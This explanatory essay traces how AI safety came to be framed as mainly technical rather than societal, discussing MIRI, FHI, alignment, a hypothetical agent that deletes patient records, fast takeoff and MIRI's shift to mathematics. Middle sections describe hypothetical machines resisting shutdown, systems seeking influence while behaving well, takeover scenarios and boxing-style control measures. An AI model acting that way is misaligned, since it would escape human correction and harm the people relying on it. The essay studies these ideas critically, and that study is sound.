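# Why AI safety came to be framed mainly as a technical problem rather than a societal one

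## What does it mean to call AI risk a technical or a societal problem?

AI safety is a field of research and policy that aims to prevent harm from artificial intelligence. It covers problems ranging from errors in today's chatbots to existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. People in the field disagree about what kind of problem AI risk is. Those who use a technical framing treat it as a defect in how a system is designed or trained, and expect research on the system to fix it. Those who use a societal framing trace it to institutions, incentives, law and power, and want to change those. Those who use a sociotechnical framing consider the system together with the people, organisations and rules around it, because they think safety depends on all of them.

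Two small organisations did much to start the field. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, in 2000. It was called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence until 2013. Its researchers came to fear that a machine far more capable than people would pursue goals in conflict with human ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research centre at the University of Oxford, in 2005 and led it until it closed in 2024. Its staff studied many existential risks, including AI. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the whole field back to Bostrom and Yudkowsky. By 2025 the technical framing had spread widely enough for Dobbe (2025) to call it dominant in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* and complain that it stood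 in the way of policy.

### Training, objectives and alignment

Most current AI systems rely on machine learning, which means they learn their behaviour from data rather than having a programmer write it out rule by rule. A model contains a great many numbers, called weights, that control how it responds to an input. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) describes training as repeatedly adjusting those weights using examples. An objective function, a formula that scores the system's behaviour, determines which adjustments count as improvements. If *w* stands for the weights and *U* for the objective function, training is a search for the *w* that gives the best average *U* over the training examples.

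Designers can rarely express what they actually want, *V*, as a formula. *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2022) therefore treats the objective function, *U*, as a proxy for *V*. If *U* is a poor proxy, researchers call this a problem of outer alignment. For example, a firm that scores its chatbot on short calls may get them because customers give up. Even if *U* is a good proxy, the trained system may still behave in ways that score poorly on *U*, which is a problem of inner alignment.

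Alignment means making an AI system act on the goals or values its designers or users intend. In practice the emphasis is on behaviour, according to the glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. The term does not specify whose intentions matter. Bengio and colleagues note that misalignment can mean conflict with the intentions of developers, users, a particular community or society. These intentions can conflict with one another, and a better training method does not determine which to follow.

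### One accident under different descriptions

*Selection and Salience (Entman)* reproduces the communication scholar Robert Entman's definition of framing, which is to select some aspects of something and make them more prominent in order to promote a definition of the problem, an account of its causes, a moral judgement and a remedy. His example was the cold-war frame in American news, in which journalists singled out foreign civil wars as problems, named communist rebels as the source and favoured US support for the other side. In a research field, a framing also determines what counts as evidence and who counts as an expert, since both depend on where people look for the cause. Frames are also hard to shift. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), a study of how people understand AI, notes that it is difficult to promote nuanced positions when people default to a familiar frame.

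In a hypothetical case, a software company sells an AI agent, a system that plans and acts with little human oversight, to keep its customers' databases tidy. The agent deletes 40,000 patient records at a chain of dental practices.

An engineer might attribute the accident to a badly specified objective. The developers trained the agent on an objective function that rewarded freeing storage and speeding up searches but did not penalize losing records that somebody might need. Deleting old files freed space and raised the score, so training produced an agent that deletes them.

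A lawyer might start some months earlier, when managers cut the trial period from eight weeks to two because a rival had announced a similar product. Engineers who wanted more time had no power to block the release. The contract put all losses on the customer, and no law required the company to pay for the damage or even report it. The company stood to gain from an early launch, while the dentists and their patients bore the risk.

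| | Badly specified objective | Release under competitive pressure, without liability |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The objective function, training logs, repeat runs in a test environment | Release schedules, internal messages, contracts, rivals' announcements |
| Remedy | A penalty for irreversible deletion, retraining, tests on old files that customers still need | Liability for lost data, compulsory incident reports, a veto for safety staff |
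| Experts | Machine-learning researchers, software engineers, security testers | Lawyers, regulators, economists, insurers, sociologists of organisations, the customers |

Both descriptions of that night are true. A better formula would probably have saved the records, and so would six more weeks of trials. The technical description has a practical advantage because an engineer can change the formula, run the agent again and see within days whether the deletions stop, whereas nobody can rerun a market under a different liability law. But changing the formula fixes only one product, and the pressure that led to the hasty launch will still be there for the next one.

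Many real accidents seem to result from a lack of will to use known techniques. Casper and Mindermann (2026), two of the lead writers of the Singapore Consensus, state that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods are not enough without stronger incentives and accountability. The first principle in the Consensus's companion report on agents is "least privilege", an old rule of computer security under which an agent gets only the permissions its task requires. Following it would have kept the invented agent from using the delete command. Yet the main report covers only technical research and leaves research on AI policy out of scope. A framing can limit a research programme even when the people who write it know that there are other causes.

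Dobbe, who works at Delft University of Technology, would reject the choice between the engineer's description and the lawyer's. He draws on system safety, a discipline that developed around accidents in complex engineered systems. He holds that safety is a property of the whole system, never of a model alone, and distinguishes it from reliability, which a single component can have. A facial recognition system can do great harm in malicious hands because it is highly accurate. Weather forecasts in aviation are often wrong, yet flying stays safe because crews update them with live measurements and train for sudden changes. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) accordingly treats an "AI system" as including its data and models, its review procedures, staff incentives, and the political and economic forces around the company.

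On this view, it is possible that no part of the system failed in the dental case. The agent maximised its score, the managers followed company rules, and the practices' backup ran on schedule. The backup kept thirty days of data, but the first patient to notice that her file was missing rang on day forty. The analyst therefore looks at how the parts interact, asking who can delete files, who would notice, and how long anyone has to undo a deletion. The remedy might be a ninety-day delay on every deletion, with an alert to a named person who has time to read it. Finding that remedy takes both safety engineers and the receptionist who knows how often old patients come back.

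This approach defines "system" broadly enough to include political and economic forces, which leaves an investigator no obvious place to stop. Kroll and colleagues accept that this kind of safety work can reduce risk but is never finished.

Calling a problem societal does not always put more responsibility on companies, either. Kroll and colleagues recall Ralph Nader's 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed*, about American cars. The car industry preferred to blame accidents on reckless drivers, traffic enforcement and road design, which drew attention away from the cars themselves. Nader's criticism brought car design back into an account of shared responsibility.

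### Three claims inside "mainly technical"

The claim that AI safety became mainly technical can be about how people define the problem, where researchers and money go, or whose judgement carries authority. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for another.

Dobbe cites the glossary of the first full *International AI Safety Report*, from 2025, which defined a system as AI models plus components such as interfaces and content filters, and left out the people who use it. The 2026 edition keeps much the same definition, but its glossary also has entries for systemic risks, which arise from how AI changes behaviour, organisations and social structures, and for a "race to the bottom", in which competition drives actors to cut back on precautions. So even a report that critics cite as an example of the technical framing combines it with a societal one.

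Any count of the people, papers or money in AI safety depends on how the field is defined. A study of published research described in Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* found that roughly two-thirds of AI safety papers propose or test concrete ways to reduce a risk, and that very few deal explicitly with extinction. The study counted engineering problems and cybersecurity as safety. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which sorts papers by field to see where research on race falls, uses a narrower definition and puts robustness work on narrow or already deployed models in a separate class.

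Authority is the hardest of the three to measure. An essay in The Conversation, written just after OpenAI announced a plan to align future superhuman systems, objected that treating alignment as a technical problem "puts power in the wrong place", because technologists should not be the ones to decide which risks and values count. That objection could be correct even if most of the money went to non-technical work. A ministry might spend nearly its whole AI budget on lawyers and inspectors and still take its list of dangers from machine-learning researchers. Conversely, the field could be made up of engineers while a parliament made every decision about release.

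Some technical methods include an implicit decision about who has authority. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (Dean, Gilbert and colleagues, 2021) compared several technical research communities and found that AI safety researchers value systems that learn human preferences by observing behaviour. With such systems, the designer avoids a contentious judgement about which values are at stake in a given setting. But someone still has to choose whose behaviour the system observes. In the dental case, it would learn different preferences from the manager, who wants a fast database, than from the patient, who wants her file.

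### How the field defines itself

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) start from a simple definition that most researchers would probably accept: a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. They call this the Safety Conception and find something close to it in the 2016 paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which addressed unintended and harmful behaviour caused by poor design. They argue that the concept researchers profess differs from the one that guides their research.

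Two habits conflict with the simple definition of AI safety. The first is to tie the field to catastrophes from future systems. As examples, Harding and Kirk-Giannini cite MIRI's explanation of why its work matters and an influential 2021 agenda that defines its subject with an "emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks". This makes work on bias, privacy or misinformation look marginal, although it plainly aims to reduce harm. The second habit is to treat AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, so that a project counts only if it uses engineering methods. This excludes proposals to license large training runs, as well as much of the philosophy from which the field began, such as Bostrom's argument that capable machines with very different goals would all have reason to acquire resources.

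Treating AI safety as a matter of preventing catastrophe restricts which harms count, while treating it as engineering restricts which methods count. These are separate restrictions. A treaty to stop states racing towards dangerous AI addresses a catastrophe by societal means, while reweighting the data behind a biased hiring model addresses an everyday harm by technical means. The term "engineering" is also ambiguous. Harding and Kirk-Giannini grant that safety engineers study a machine's social setting, and Dobbe and Kroll draw on safety engineering to argue for a broader field.

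Harding and Kirk-Giannini give two arguments for the simple definition. First, they argue that it explains why the field's central projects belong together. The catastrophic definition explains this badly, because most technical work consists of experiments on existing models. The hate speech and the bomb instructions that a language model produces, for example, both come from the text it learned from. Second, they argue that the simple definition would lead to less harm. They compare an imagined research community that picks projects and advisers purely by their expected contribution to reducing harm with others that exclude some harms or methods in advance, and conclude that the first would do better.

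This second argument is nearly true by definition, since a community that ranks every project on its merits will choose better than one that considers only some projects. But funders cannot see merit directly and use categories as shortcuts, so the practical question is which shortcut misleads them least. Some readers may fear that work on catastrophes would suffer. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that it would lose its automatic priority but keep whatever priority it can earn. They also suspect it would not earn first place, so their reply will not reassure those readers much.

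Harding and Kirk-Giannini recommend that conferences and journals publish research on social harms and on catastrophic harms side by side. They also say that AI companies should not run separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, that funders should consider work that doesn't mention existential risk, and that politicians seeking advice on AI safety should hear from both groups of researchers. But their definition of AI safety leaves out much work on power and legitimacy, because its questions are not naturally framed in terms of reducing harm. One such question is whether a software company had any right to give an agent access to patients' files, which would arise even if the agent had deleted nothing.

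Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, approach the same dispute from traditional safety science, which defines a safe system as one free from unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. By that standard, systemic injustice and human extinction are both recent additions. Harding and Kirk-Giannini regard the focus on catastrophe as narrowing the concept of safety, but to a safety engineer it expands the concept. Fearnley and Habli do not say whether the expansion is progress on balance. A wider concept helps people recognise harms they used to overlook, but it can also draw attention away from the gravest ones.

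Each side can find some support in the history of the phrase "AI safety". David Krueger, a founding research director of the British government's AI safety institute, recalls in *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* that people worried about existential risk adopted the phrase around 2015. He thinks they wanted legitimacy and gained some by including problems such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing. He writes that the phrase is now shorthand for existential safety again, though it also covers a larger set of concerns. *Whose Safety?* reports that by late 2026 a narrow definition had become dominant in the safety frameworks of leading AI developers. This definition covers research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misuse, loss of control and catastrophe, and it leaves discrimination and unaccountable decisions to AI ethics.

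## What did the first AI risk researchers ask, and where was society in their picture?

In his chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2006) reported that he knew of no major earlier works on AI as a danger to the whole world. There was also no dangerous system to study. Between 2000 and 2014, he, Nick Bostrom and a small circle around them worked mostly with thought experiments, decision theory and economics. They studied superintelligence, which Bostrom defined as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". They asked what goals such a machine would pursue, whose values it should have, and whether anyone could control it.

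### Goals, values and control

Yudkowsky worried that people guess at a machine's goals by imagining themselves in its place. Any two AI designs, he wrote, might resemble each other less than a person resembles a petunia. He preferred the term "optimization process" for anything that steers the future towards a small set of outcomes. Natural selection is one example, and there is no reason to expect it to be kind. He used "Friendly AI" to mean the knowledge people would need to build a powerful optimization process whose target is good for them.

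In his orthogonality thesis, Bostrom made the related claim that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, so a highly intelligent machine could have making paperclips as its only goal. In his instrumental convergence thesis, he argued that machines with very different goals would share the same intermediate aims. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) lists these as self-preservation, keeping its goals intact, better cognition, better technology and more resources. The paperclip machine would make no more paperclips if somebody switched it off, so it has a reason to prevent that, even though nobody gave it survival as a goal.

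Giving the machine a modest goal may not help. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023) retells a version of the paperclip story in which the owners ask the machine to make one million paperclips and then shut down. Because the machine can never be entirely certain of its count, it keeps counting and has a reason to turn the whole planet into counting equipment.

In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed Coherent Extrapolated Volition as an answer to the question of whose values the machine should have. The machine would work out what we would wish "if we knew more, thought faster" and had grown up farther together, and act where those wishes agree. He wanted it to extrapolate because values change. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues remark in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2010) that an AI with the explicit values of 1800 might now be fighting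 to bring back slavery.

Burden points out that Coherent Extrapolated Volition, which was more a design philosophy than a blueprint, leaves open how much agreement is enough. Parliaments and courts handle that question with votes, rights and appeals, and can later reverse their decisions. Under the proposal, programmers would choose a rule for combining people's wishes and the machine would apply it, so society would supply the values but decide very little.

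Bostrom called the third question the control problem. He thought people would probably get only one chance to solve it, because an unfriendly superintelligence would stop them from replacing it or changing its preferences. The control methods he described either limit what the machine can do, for instance by keeping it in a sealed environment, or select what it wants.

Yudkowsky divided failures into technical ones, where the program does not work the way its programmers think it does, and philosophical ones, where it works but they have built the wrong thing. Both are mistakes by the programmers, so neither category covers a project whose engineers know what to do but skip it because a rival is ahead.

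### The fast-takeoff argument

Much of the early literature relies on one chain of reasoning, though its authors were not equally confident in it:

1. An AI that can improve its own design becomes far more powerful than everyone else, faster than anyone can respond.
2. From then on its goals settle what happens, because nobody can stop or correct it.
3. Most possible goals are bad for people, since a machine pursuing them would take resources that people need.
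4. The design of the first such machine's goals therefore decides everything.

Institutions have no role in this picture because they act too slowly. In one of Yudkowsky's scenarios, a machine learns to predict how proteins fold, orders custom-made proteins by courier, and has the beginnings of its own molecular factories about a week later. Courts take months to act and legislatures take years, so whatever protects people has to be built into the machine beforehand.

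Yudkowsky distinguished local strategies, which one determined group can carry out, from majoritarian ones, which need most people to cooperate, and unanimous ones, which fail if anybody defects. He thought raising a hundred million dollars was vastly easier than pushing through a global political change. He concluded that if the first machine past the threshold determines the future, a local strategy can work, because one team has to get Friendly AI right once, before anyone else builds a machine to a lower standard.

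The first step carries most of the weight, and there was little evidence for it. Yudkowsky admitted that he could not calculate the odds of a sharp jump in intelligence, though he thought one likely. The disagreement is easier to see in a simple growth model. Let *I* stand for a machine's ability to do AI research, and suppose that

d*I*/d*t* = *c* × *I*^*a*

where *c* is a positive constant and *a* expresses how much extra ability helps in finding the next improvement. If *a* is below 1, the percentage growth rate falls over time. If *a* equals 1, ability grows like money at compound interest. If *a* is above 1, the formula reaches infinity at a finite date, which in practice means that growth accelerates until it meets some physical limit. Nobody knew which case was the right one. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, proposed that each side write down its curve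 for the return on investment in intelligence, so that historical evidence could count against it, and he left the main questions open.

Even after a slow start of several comfortable years, progress could accelerate abruptly. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of proposals for dealing with artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine at or above human level across a wide range of tasks), attributes this to a bottleneck, the work that people still do. If people do a share *h* of the research and machines do the rest almost instantly, research can go at most 1/*h* times as fast as before. Automating half of it doubles the speed at best, but once people do only one per cent, the limit is a hundredfold.

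The economist Robin Hanson argued the point with Yudkowsky in exchanges that MIRI published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson also thought growth could become extremely fast. Bostrom reports Hanson's estimates that the world economy doubled every 224,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 909 years in farming societies and every 6.3 years in the industrial age. Another jump of that size would bring the doubling time down to about two weeks. But Hanson saw the arrival of AGI mainly as an economic transition, like the Industrial Revolution, and doubted that it was a major risk to humanity. J. Storrs Hall, another early writer on AI, argued that a machine would do better to specialise and trade than to improve itself alone.

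The first step therefore depends on two separate assumptions, fast growth and concentrated power. An economy that doubles every two weeks might still have property, contracts and thousands of competing machines. Hall did not find this entirely reassuring, because a community of trading machines might improve together and leave people behind.

The third step is weaker than it looks, because it counts possible goals and engineers do not pick goals at random. The orthogonality thesis shows that a clever machine could have a terrible goal, but not how likely a particular team is to build one. Yudkowsky answered that goals close to human values can be terrible too. A machine that had most human values but did not value novelty might fill a solar system with minds that repeat one very pleasant experience forever. Whether values are that fragile was disputed at the time and still is.

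Critics also complained that they could not find the whole argument in one place. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea* (2010), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel wrote that he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had published on the subject and still had to construct the argument himself. Bostrom's book largely addressed this complaint, but the premises remained open to dispute. According to a Lawfare review of a recent book by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, the book's thesis depends on three unsettled questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before the first superhuman system arrives.

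Even if all of the premises hold, the conclusion that design "decides everything" goes too far, because somebody has to build the first machine, and the conditions they work under affect how careful they are. *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman, assumes that the first advanced AI will be enormously powerful and derives an institutional problem from that assumption. In their model, each team has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus *s* wins the race, and its machine causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Extra teams and greater enmity between them can raise the danger. Better information about rivals can raise it too, so transparency may not calm a race.

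Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that some measures, such as agreements to share power after an intelligence explosion, are feasible only before it begins. A fast takeoff therefore makes early institutional work more urgent, if such work can succeed at all.

The early researchers mostly doubted that society could restrict AI development, and this doubt shaped the technical framing as much as the theory of takeoff did. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues considered global restriction of AI but set it aside because AI's benefits, and the competitive advantage it offers, would make a treaty difficult to enforce. For this reason, they wrote, the Singularity Institute's primary approach was to promote Friendly AI. Their judgement about politics may have been sound, but their paper gives it one sentence and does not compare an AI treaty with any existing treaty.

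The local strategy also left open who had the right to carry it out. Wei Dai, in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025), argues that there were good reasons to reject the institute's plan to build such a machine itself, even before anyone knew how hard alignment was. A small team working fast and in secret could not trust its own checks. Cryptographers have published security proofs and found out years later that an assumption was wrong, even with the whole research community looking for mistakes. Dai also doubts that speed and secrecy leave room for any fair process of governance. One commenter replied that a large international project would be procedurally more ethical but would probably end no better, since it would face the same unsolved problems and put its own key staff within reach of enormous power.

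### If progress is gradual

Yudkowsky knew that his conclusion depended on how fast AI advanced. If no single builder could cause a global catastrophe, he wrote, it might be enough for most AIs to be Friendly, and the law could help by requiring researchers to report publicly how they keep their AIs Friendly, or by penalising those whose AIs cause damage. He prepared for sudden progress because he expected the technical work to be useful if progress was gradual, too.

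This hedge was reasonable for a technical researcher, but it works much less well for institutions. By Yudkowsky's own account, a political movement needs decades, so a field that prepares only for the sudden case will have no laws ready if the gradual case happens.

The best-known account of the gradual case came later, in *What failure looks like* (2019) by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. He imagined a world that already uses AI broadly, and called the first half of his account "You get what you measure". Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. It is much harder to train a system to help Bob find out whom he has good reason to vote for, because the result is hard to score. Machines might therefore become very good at raising profits and lowering the number of reported crimes, while companies and the police do less of what people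 actually wanted from them and people slowly lose the ability to change society's course.

In the second half, training produces some systems that seek influence, because seeking it happens to earn good scores. They behave well as long as that helps them gain influence. During a war or some other shock, many of them fail at once, and people depend on them too much to recover.

Institutions are involved at every stage. Somebody decided to judge the police by reported crimes, and an auditor or a newspaper could show that the figure no longer matched the actual amount of crime. But the technical problem would remain, because even a better-run ministry would not know how to train a system on a goal it can't measure. Christiano thought the basic problems would be much the same in a fast takeoff, but would occur inside one AI lab instead of across the world. Fewer people would then be in a position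 to notice them.

When many powerful systems coexist, further problems arise that a better objective function cannot solve. Bostrom's chapter on "multipolar scenarios", in which no single system dominates, deals with wages, unemployment, welfare and unification by treaty. Sotala and Yampolskiy warn that competition could favour the machines least constrained by respect for human values. Gradual progress gives institutions a role, but they may not perform it well. Sotala and Yampolskiy also describe a route to catastrophe without any sudden jump, in which people hand over one decision after another until they can no longer replace the machines that make them.

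### The societal answers on the table

Early researchers did write about societal answers to AI risk. In the 2010 paper that put Friendly AI first, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues also wrote that "major technological risks are ultimately navigated by society as a whole". One of the four research programmes they hoped to start was on "institutional improvements", including better forecasting, methods for international cooperation, and ways to avoid an arms race that the competitor most willing to sacrifice safety would win.

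MIRI and Bostrom's institute, FHI, pursued some of this as "strategic research". In a review of its work in 2013, MIRI described the aim as clarifying how the future is likely to unfold and what people can do now to improve it. Its staff and collaborators worked on the model of AI races, asked how well policy-makers would handle AGI, and spent more than 100 hours commenting on drafts of Bostrom's book. Progress was slow, and Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's director, guessed that it might take ten doctoral theses to shift the odds on one strategic question by a factor of two. By then MIRI was moving its own work towards mathematics, while FHI's strategic work contributed to later governance research at Oxford.

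*Superintelligence* discusses societal questions at length. Its chapters on multipolar scenarios and "the strategic picture" take up 53 of its 260 pages, compared with 75 for the four chapters on controlling a superintelligence and choosing its values. The strategic chapter covers races between projects, the benefits of collaboration, and "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that reduce the danger. But Bostrom's preface and opening fable both introduce the subject through the control problem. In the fable, sparrows go looking for an owl egg before they know how to tame an owl. The fable also involves a collective decision, since the flock leaves despite a warning.

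Sotala, who worked at MIRI, and Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, compiled the period's fullest survey of the field's ideas. They divided these into societal proposals, external constraints on a machine, and internal constraints built into its design. The societal proposals fill about nine pages, slightly more than the internal constraints. But the societal category was loose and included doing nothing and copying human minds into computers.

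| Societal proposal | What people had suggested | Verdict of Sotala and Yampolskiy |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | AGI is remote or harmless, or human extinction would not matter | Rejected, because it requires too much confidence in one of these claims or in the claim that early work is useless |
| Integrate AGIs with society | Property law, taxes to support people, better values in society at large | Needs a gradual takeoff and safe AGIs to enforce the rules, so safe design should come first |
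| Regulate research | Review boards, public money for safety, treaties, international surveillance | Generally supported, though the best form is unclear and the obstacles are large |
| Enhance human abilities | Brain-computer interfaces, running human minds on computers | Might buy time, but probably not sufficient |
| Relinquish the technology | Bans on AGI, limits on computer hardware | Not viable, for lack of any precedent with such a general technology |

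Some of the entries were specific. Grant Wilson proposed a treaty under which states would have to regulate or temporarily prohibit a line of research once a body of experts found a "reasonable level of concern". Shulman suggested that machines could act as treaty inspectors with full access to a country's secrets, if they could report only violations. The writer Gwern Branwen noticed that progress in computing depended on a few expensive chip factories, which made them easy to regulate and hard to hide.

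Sotala and Yampolskiy saw serious obstacles to regulation. A single country that refused to cooperate could undo a global agreement, and secret AGI research would be harder to detect than a nuclear programme. They still supported regulation because an arms race seemed to them one of the worst possible outcomes. But they agreed with those who saw more funding for safe AGI research as the primary solution.

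Sotala and Yampolskiy's discussion of integrating AI into society shows how a societal proposal could turn into a technical one. Hanson had argued that people should care less about what machines want than about whether they obey the law. He thought humanity might live as retired people do, keeping their savings even though the young could band together and take them. Sotala and Yampolskiy replied that the number of working horses in Britain fell from 3.25 million in 1901 to fewer than two million by 1924, because the wage at which a horse could still find work no longer paid for its feed. They added that even if clever machines respected property, they could still talk people into a series of bad trades.

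The law would therefore need strong enforcement. Humans could not enforce it for long against much more capable machines, so the enforcers would have to be AGIs that share human values, and somebody would first have to know how to build those. Sotala and Yampolskiy added that with this knowledge, things might go well even in a fast takeoff, and that it was therefore better to concentrate on safe design.

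The argument shows that integration needs safe design, but not that safe design can do without institutions. Sotala and Yampolskiy suggest otherwise earlier in the same survey, where they write that making only some AGIs safe is not enough, and that any solution needs a mechanism to make nearly all of them safe or to keep the rest from doing great harm. Unless the first safe machine takes control of the world, that mechanism has to include regulation, liability or a treaty, because the existence of a safe design doesn't ensure that rival companies will adopt it.

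### Yampolskiy's case for safety engineering

Yampolskiy (2013) had already made one of the earliest explicit calls to treat the whole subject as engineering, in *Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering*. He criticised machine ethics, a field that tries to give machines the ability to make moral decisions, and complained that most of its papers were purely philosophical debates over which moral code to install. No code could satisfy humanity as a whole, he argued, because people do not share one set of ethical norms, and a machine that matched human moral performance would also do some immoral things, as humans do. He wanted machines that are "inherently safe and law abiding", and he wanted practising computer scientists to take over from theoreticians and philosophers, with their own journals, conferences and experiments.

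One of his methods was to confine a superintelligent machine and ask it only "safe questions", which people could have answered without it. Suppose a scientist has two equally promising cures for cancer, each of which takes three years to test, and asks the machine which to test first. The answer is a single bit, which leaves little room for a hidden message, and the worst result is a three-year delay. He set the field a harder task as its grand challenge, which was to develop a self-improving system in which every new generation can prove its own safety to outside examiners.

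Moral disagreement is a good reason to look for something testable, but engineers still have to decide which harms count and how much risk is acceptable, and people disagree about that too. Requiring machines to be "law abiding" just leaves those decisions to legislators. Yampolskiy and Fox restated the proposal in *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence* and based the new science on "maximizing for what humans value", which brought back the moral question that safety engineering was supposed to avoid.

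Yampolskiy also thought that engineering was not enough. In the same paper he called AGI research unethical and compared it to human cloning and the development of chemical weapons. He proposed that expert boards, modelled on those that review medical research, examine every AI research proposal. Projects that might lead to uncontrolled AGI would lose their funding or face a partial or complete ban, with an exception for work on safety and control.

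## Why did MIRI turn from philosophy and outreach to mathematics?

In April 2013, after three months of planning and advice from more than 20 outsiders, MIRI announced in its strategy for the year that it would put less effort into public outreach and shift its research to "Friendly AI math research" (MIRI, 2013). Yampolskiy was urging a similar change on the whole field, though he wanted it to turn to computer scientists rather than mathematicians.

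MIRI had just given up two of its three activities, leaving only research. It moved its training in rational thinking to a separate organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality, and Singularity University acquired the Singularity Summit, the annual conference that brought MIRI's concerns to thousands of people. MIRI was unsure that more outreach would achieve much. It also saw that FHI at Oxford and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge were taking up the work with a prestige it could not match.

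### What counted as research

MIRI sorted its research into three kinds. Expository research explained what insiders had already worked out, much of which existed only in conversation or on old mailing lists. Strategic research included the model of AI races, and Friendly AI research dealt with designing a self-improving AI that would keep its humane goals.

MIRI divided the problems in Friendly AI research into "philosophy problems" and "math problems". It called a problem philosophical if it was still too confusing for anyone to state precisely, and gave the example of how to extrapolate human values. A math problem is one that someone can write down and try to prove. MIRI hoped that researchers would eventually turn every philosophy problem into a math problem, as Claude Shannon had done with information and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had done with rational choice.

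These precedents are less encouraging than they look. Shannon found a measure of information by setting aside what messages mean. Von Neumann and Morgenstern described how to choose consistently once you have preferences, but not which preferences to have. Each theory left out part of the original question, and a similar theory of human values could leave out the part that matters.

MIRI planned little expository work for 2013 because Bostrom's book and Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey were about to appear. It gave strategic research a minority of the budget. It also put off the philosophy problems, for much the same reasons it gave for cutting back on strategy.

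### The reasons MIRI gave

MIRI turned to mathematics partly because good strategic research was hard to buy. Few people had the knowledge and analytic ability to do it, and newcomers struggled to catch up because insiders had written down so little. MIRI was partly responsible for this shortage, since much of the unwritten analysis was its own staff's. But a mathematics workshop cost about $5,000, and the first, with four participants in November 2012, had already produced a new result in logic. Newcomers had trouble with the mathematics too. MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014) acknowledged that they found it difficult to contribute at its workshops and needed better tutorials and more time. MIRI planned to hold research workshops mostly or only for "veterans".

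MIRI also claimed a comparative advantage. Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to develop the technical theory of Friendly AI, and MIRI had become a hub for people who worked on it. Comparative advantage is a sensible basis for a small organisation to decide how to spend its money, but it can't be used to work out how much mathematics a whole field needs, and it works only if somebody else does the other jobs.

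MIRI argued that mathematics could attract academics more easily than strategic research could. Strategic research crossed disciplines, was unavoidably speculative, and relied on assumptions that other academics might not share, such as the orthogonality thesis. A mathematician with the right background could quickly understand a crisply stated problem and enjoy working on it, MIRI wrote, "whether or not they think it's a socially important problem". As evidence, it cited the reception of the result from the first workshop. Within hours of MIRI's posting a draft on its blog, Timothy Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal, and several other professional mathematicians had read it and commented. In a comment on *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, the announcement on the discussion site LessWrong, one reader was very happy that Gowers and another prominent mathematician, John Baez, seemed to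 be taking an interest.

But a quick comment takes little effort, and MIRI needed people who would spend years on these problems. In mid-2014 MIRI said it was still the only place with full-time jobs in Friendly AI research. It was also preparing a book of Yudkowsky's LessWrong essays, partly because the people who had contributed most to the research had read and been influenced by them. So the most productive contributors had absorbed MIRI's outlook, even though the argument had been that nobody would need to.

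Even where the argument holds, it favours clearly stated problems rather than technical ones as such, because clear statements attract mathematicians. *Racing to the Precipice* models competing AI teams and poses a clearly stated problem about institutions, which a game theorist could extend without sharing the fears that motivated it. MIRI could have sought academic attention with more problems like this.

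MIRI and its critics disagreed about how crisp a problem had to be before other researchers could work on it. In October 2013 Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser, MIRI's director, met three of these critics: Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell, Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science at Stanford, and Dario Amodei, then a biophysicist there and now the head of the AI company Anthropic. According to MIRI's summary (2014), Steinhardt and Amodei thought a plain-English description was enough, because academics are trained to formalise a problem once they understand it. Yudkowsky thought academics rarely managed this, and that MIRI would have to get a problem 50 or 80 per cent solved before it could hand it to anyone, a standard that few questions about law or politics would ever meet.

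### A machine that cannot trust its successor

MIRI's standard example of a precisely defined problem was the "Löbian obstacle", which arises for an AI that rewrites its own code many times. If each rewrite has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of corrupting the AI's goals, the chance that they survive a thousand rewrites is 0.999^1000, or about 37 per cent. Testing every new version lowers the risk per rewrite but doesn't eliminate it, so the risk still accumulates.

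In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) suggested that something like mathematical proof might avoid this, because whatever follows from true axioms is true, however long the chain of reasoning. They therefore studied machines that build a successor only after proving that the successor will behave well.

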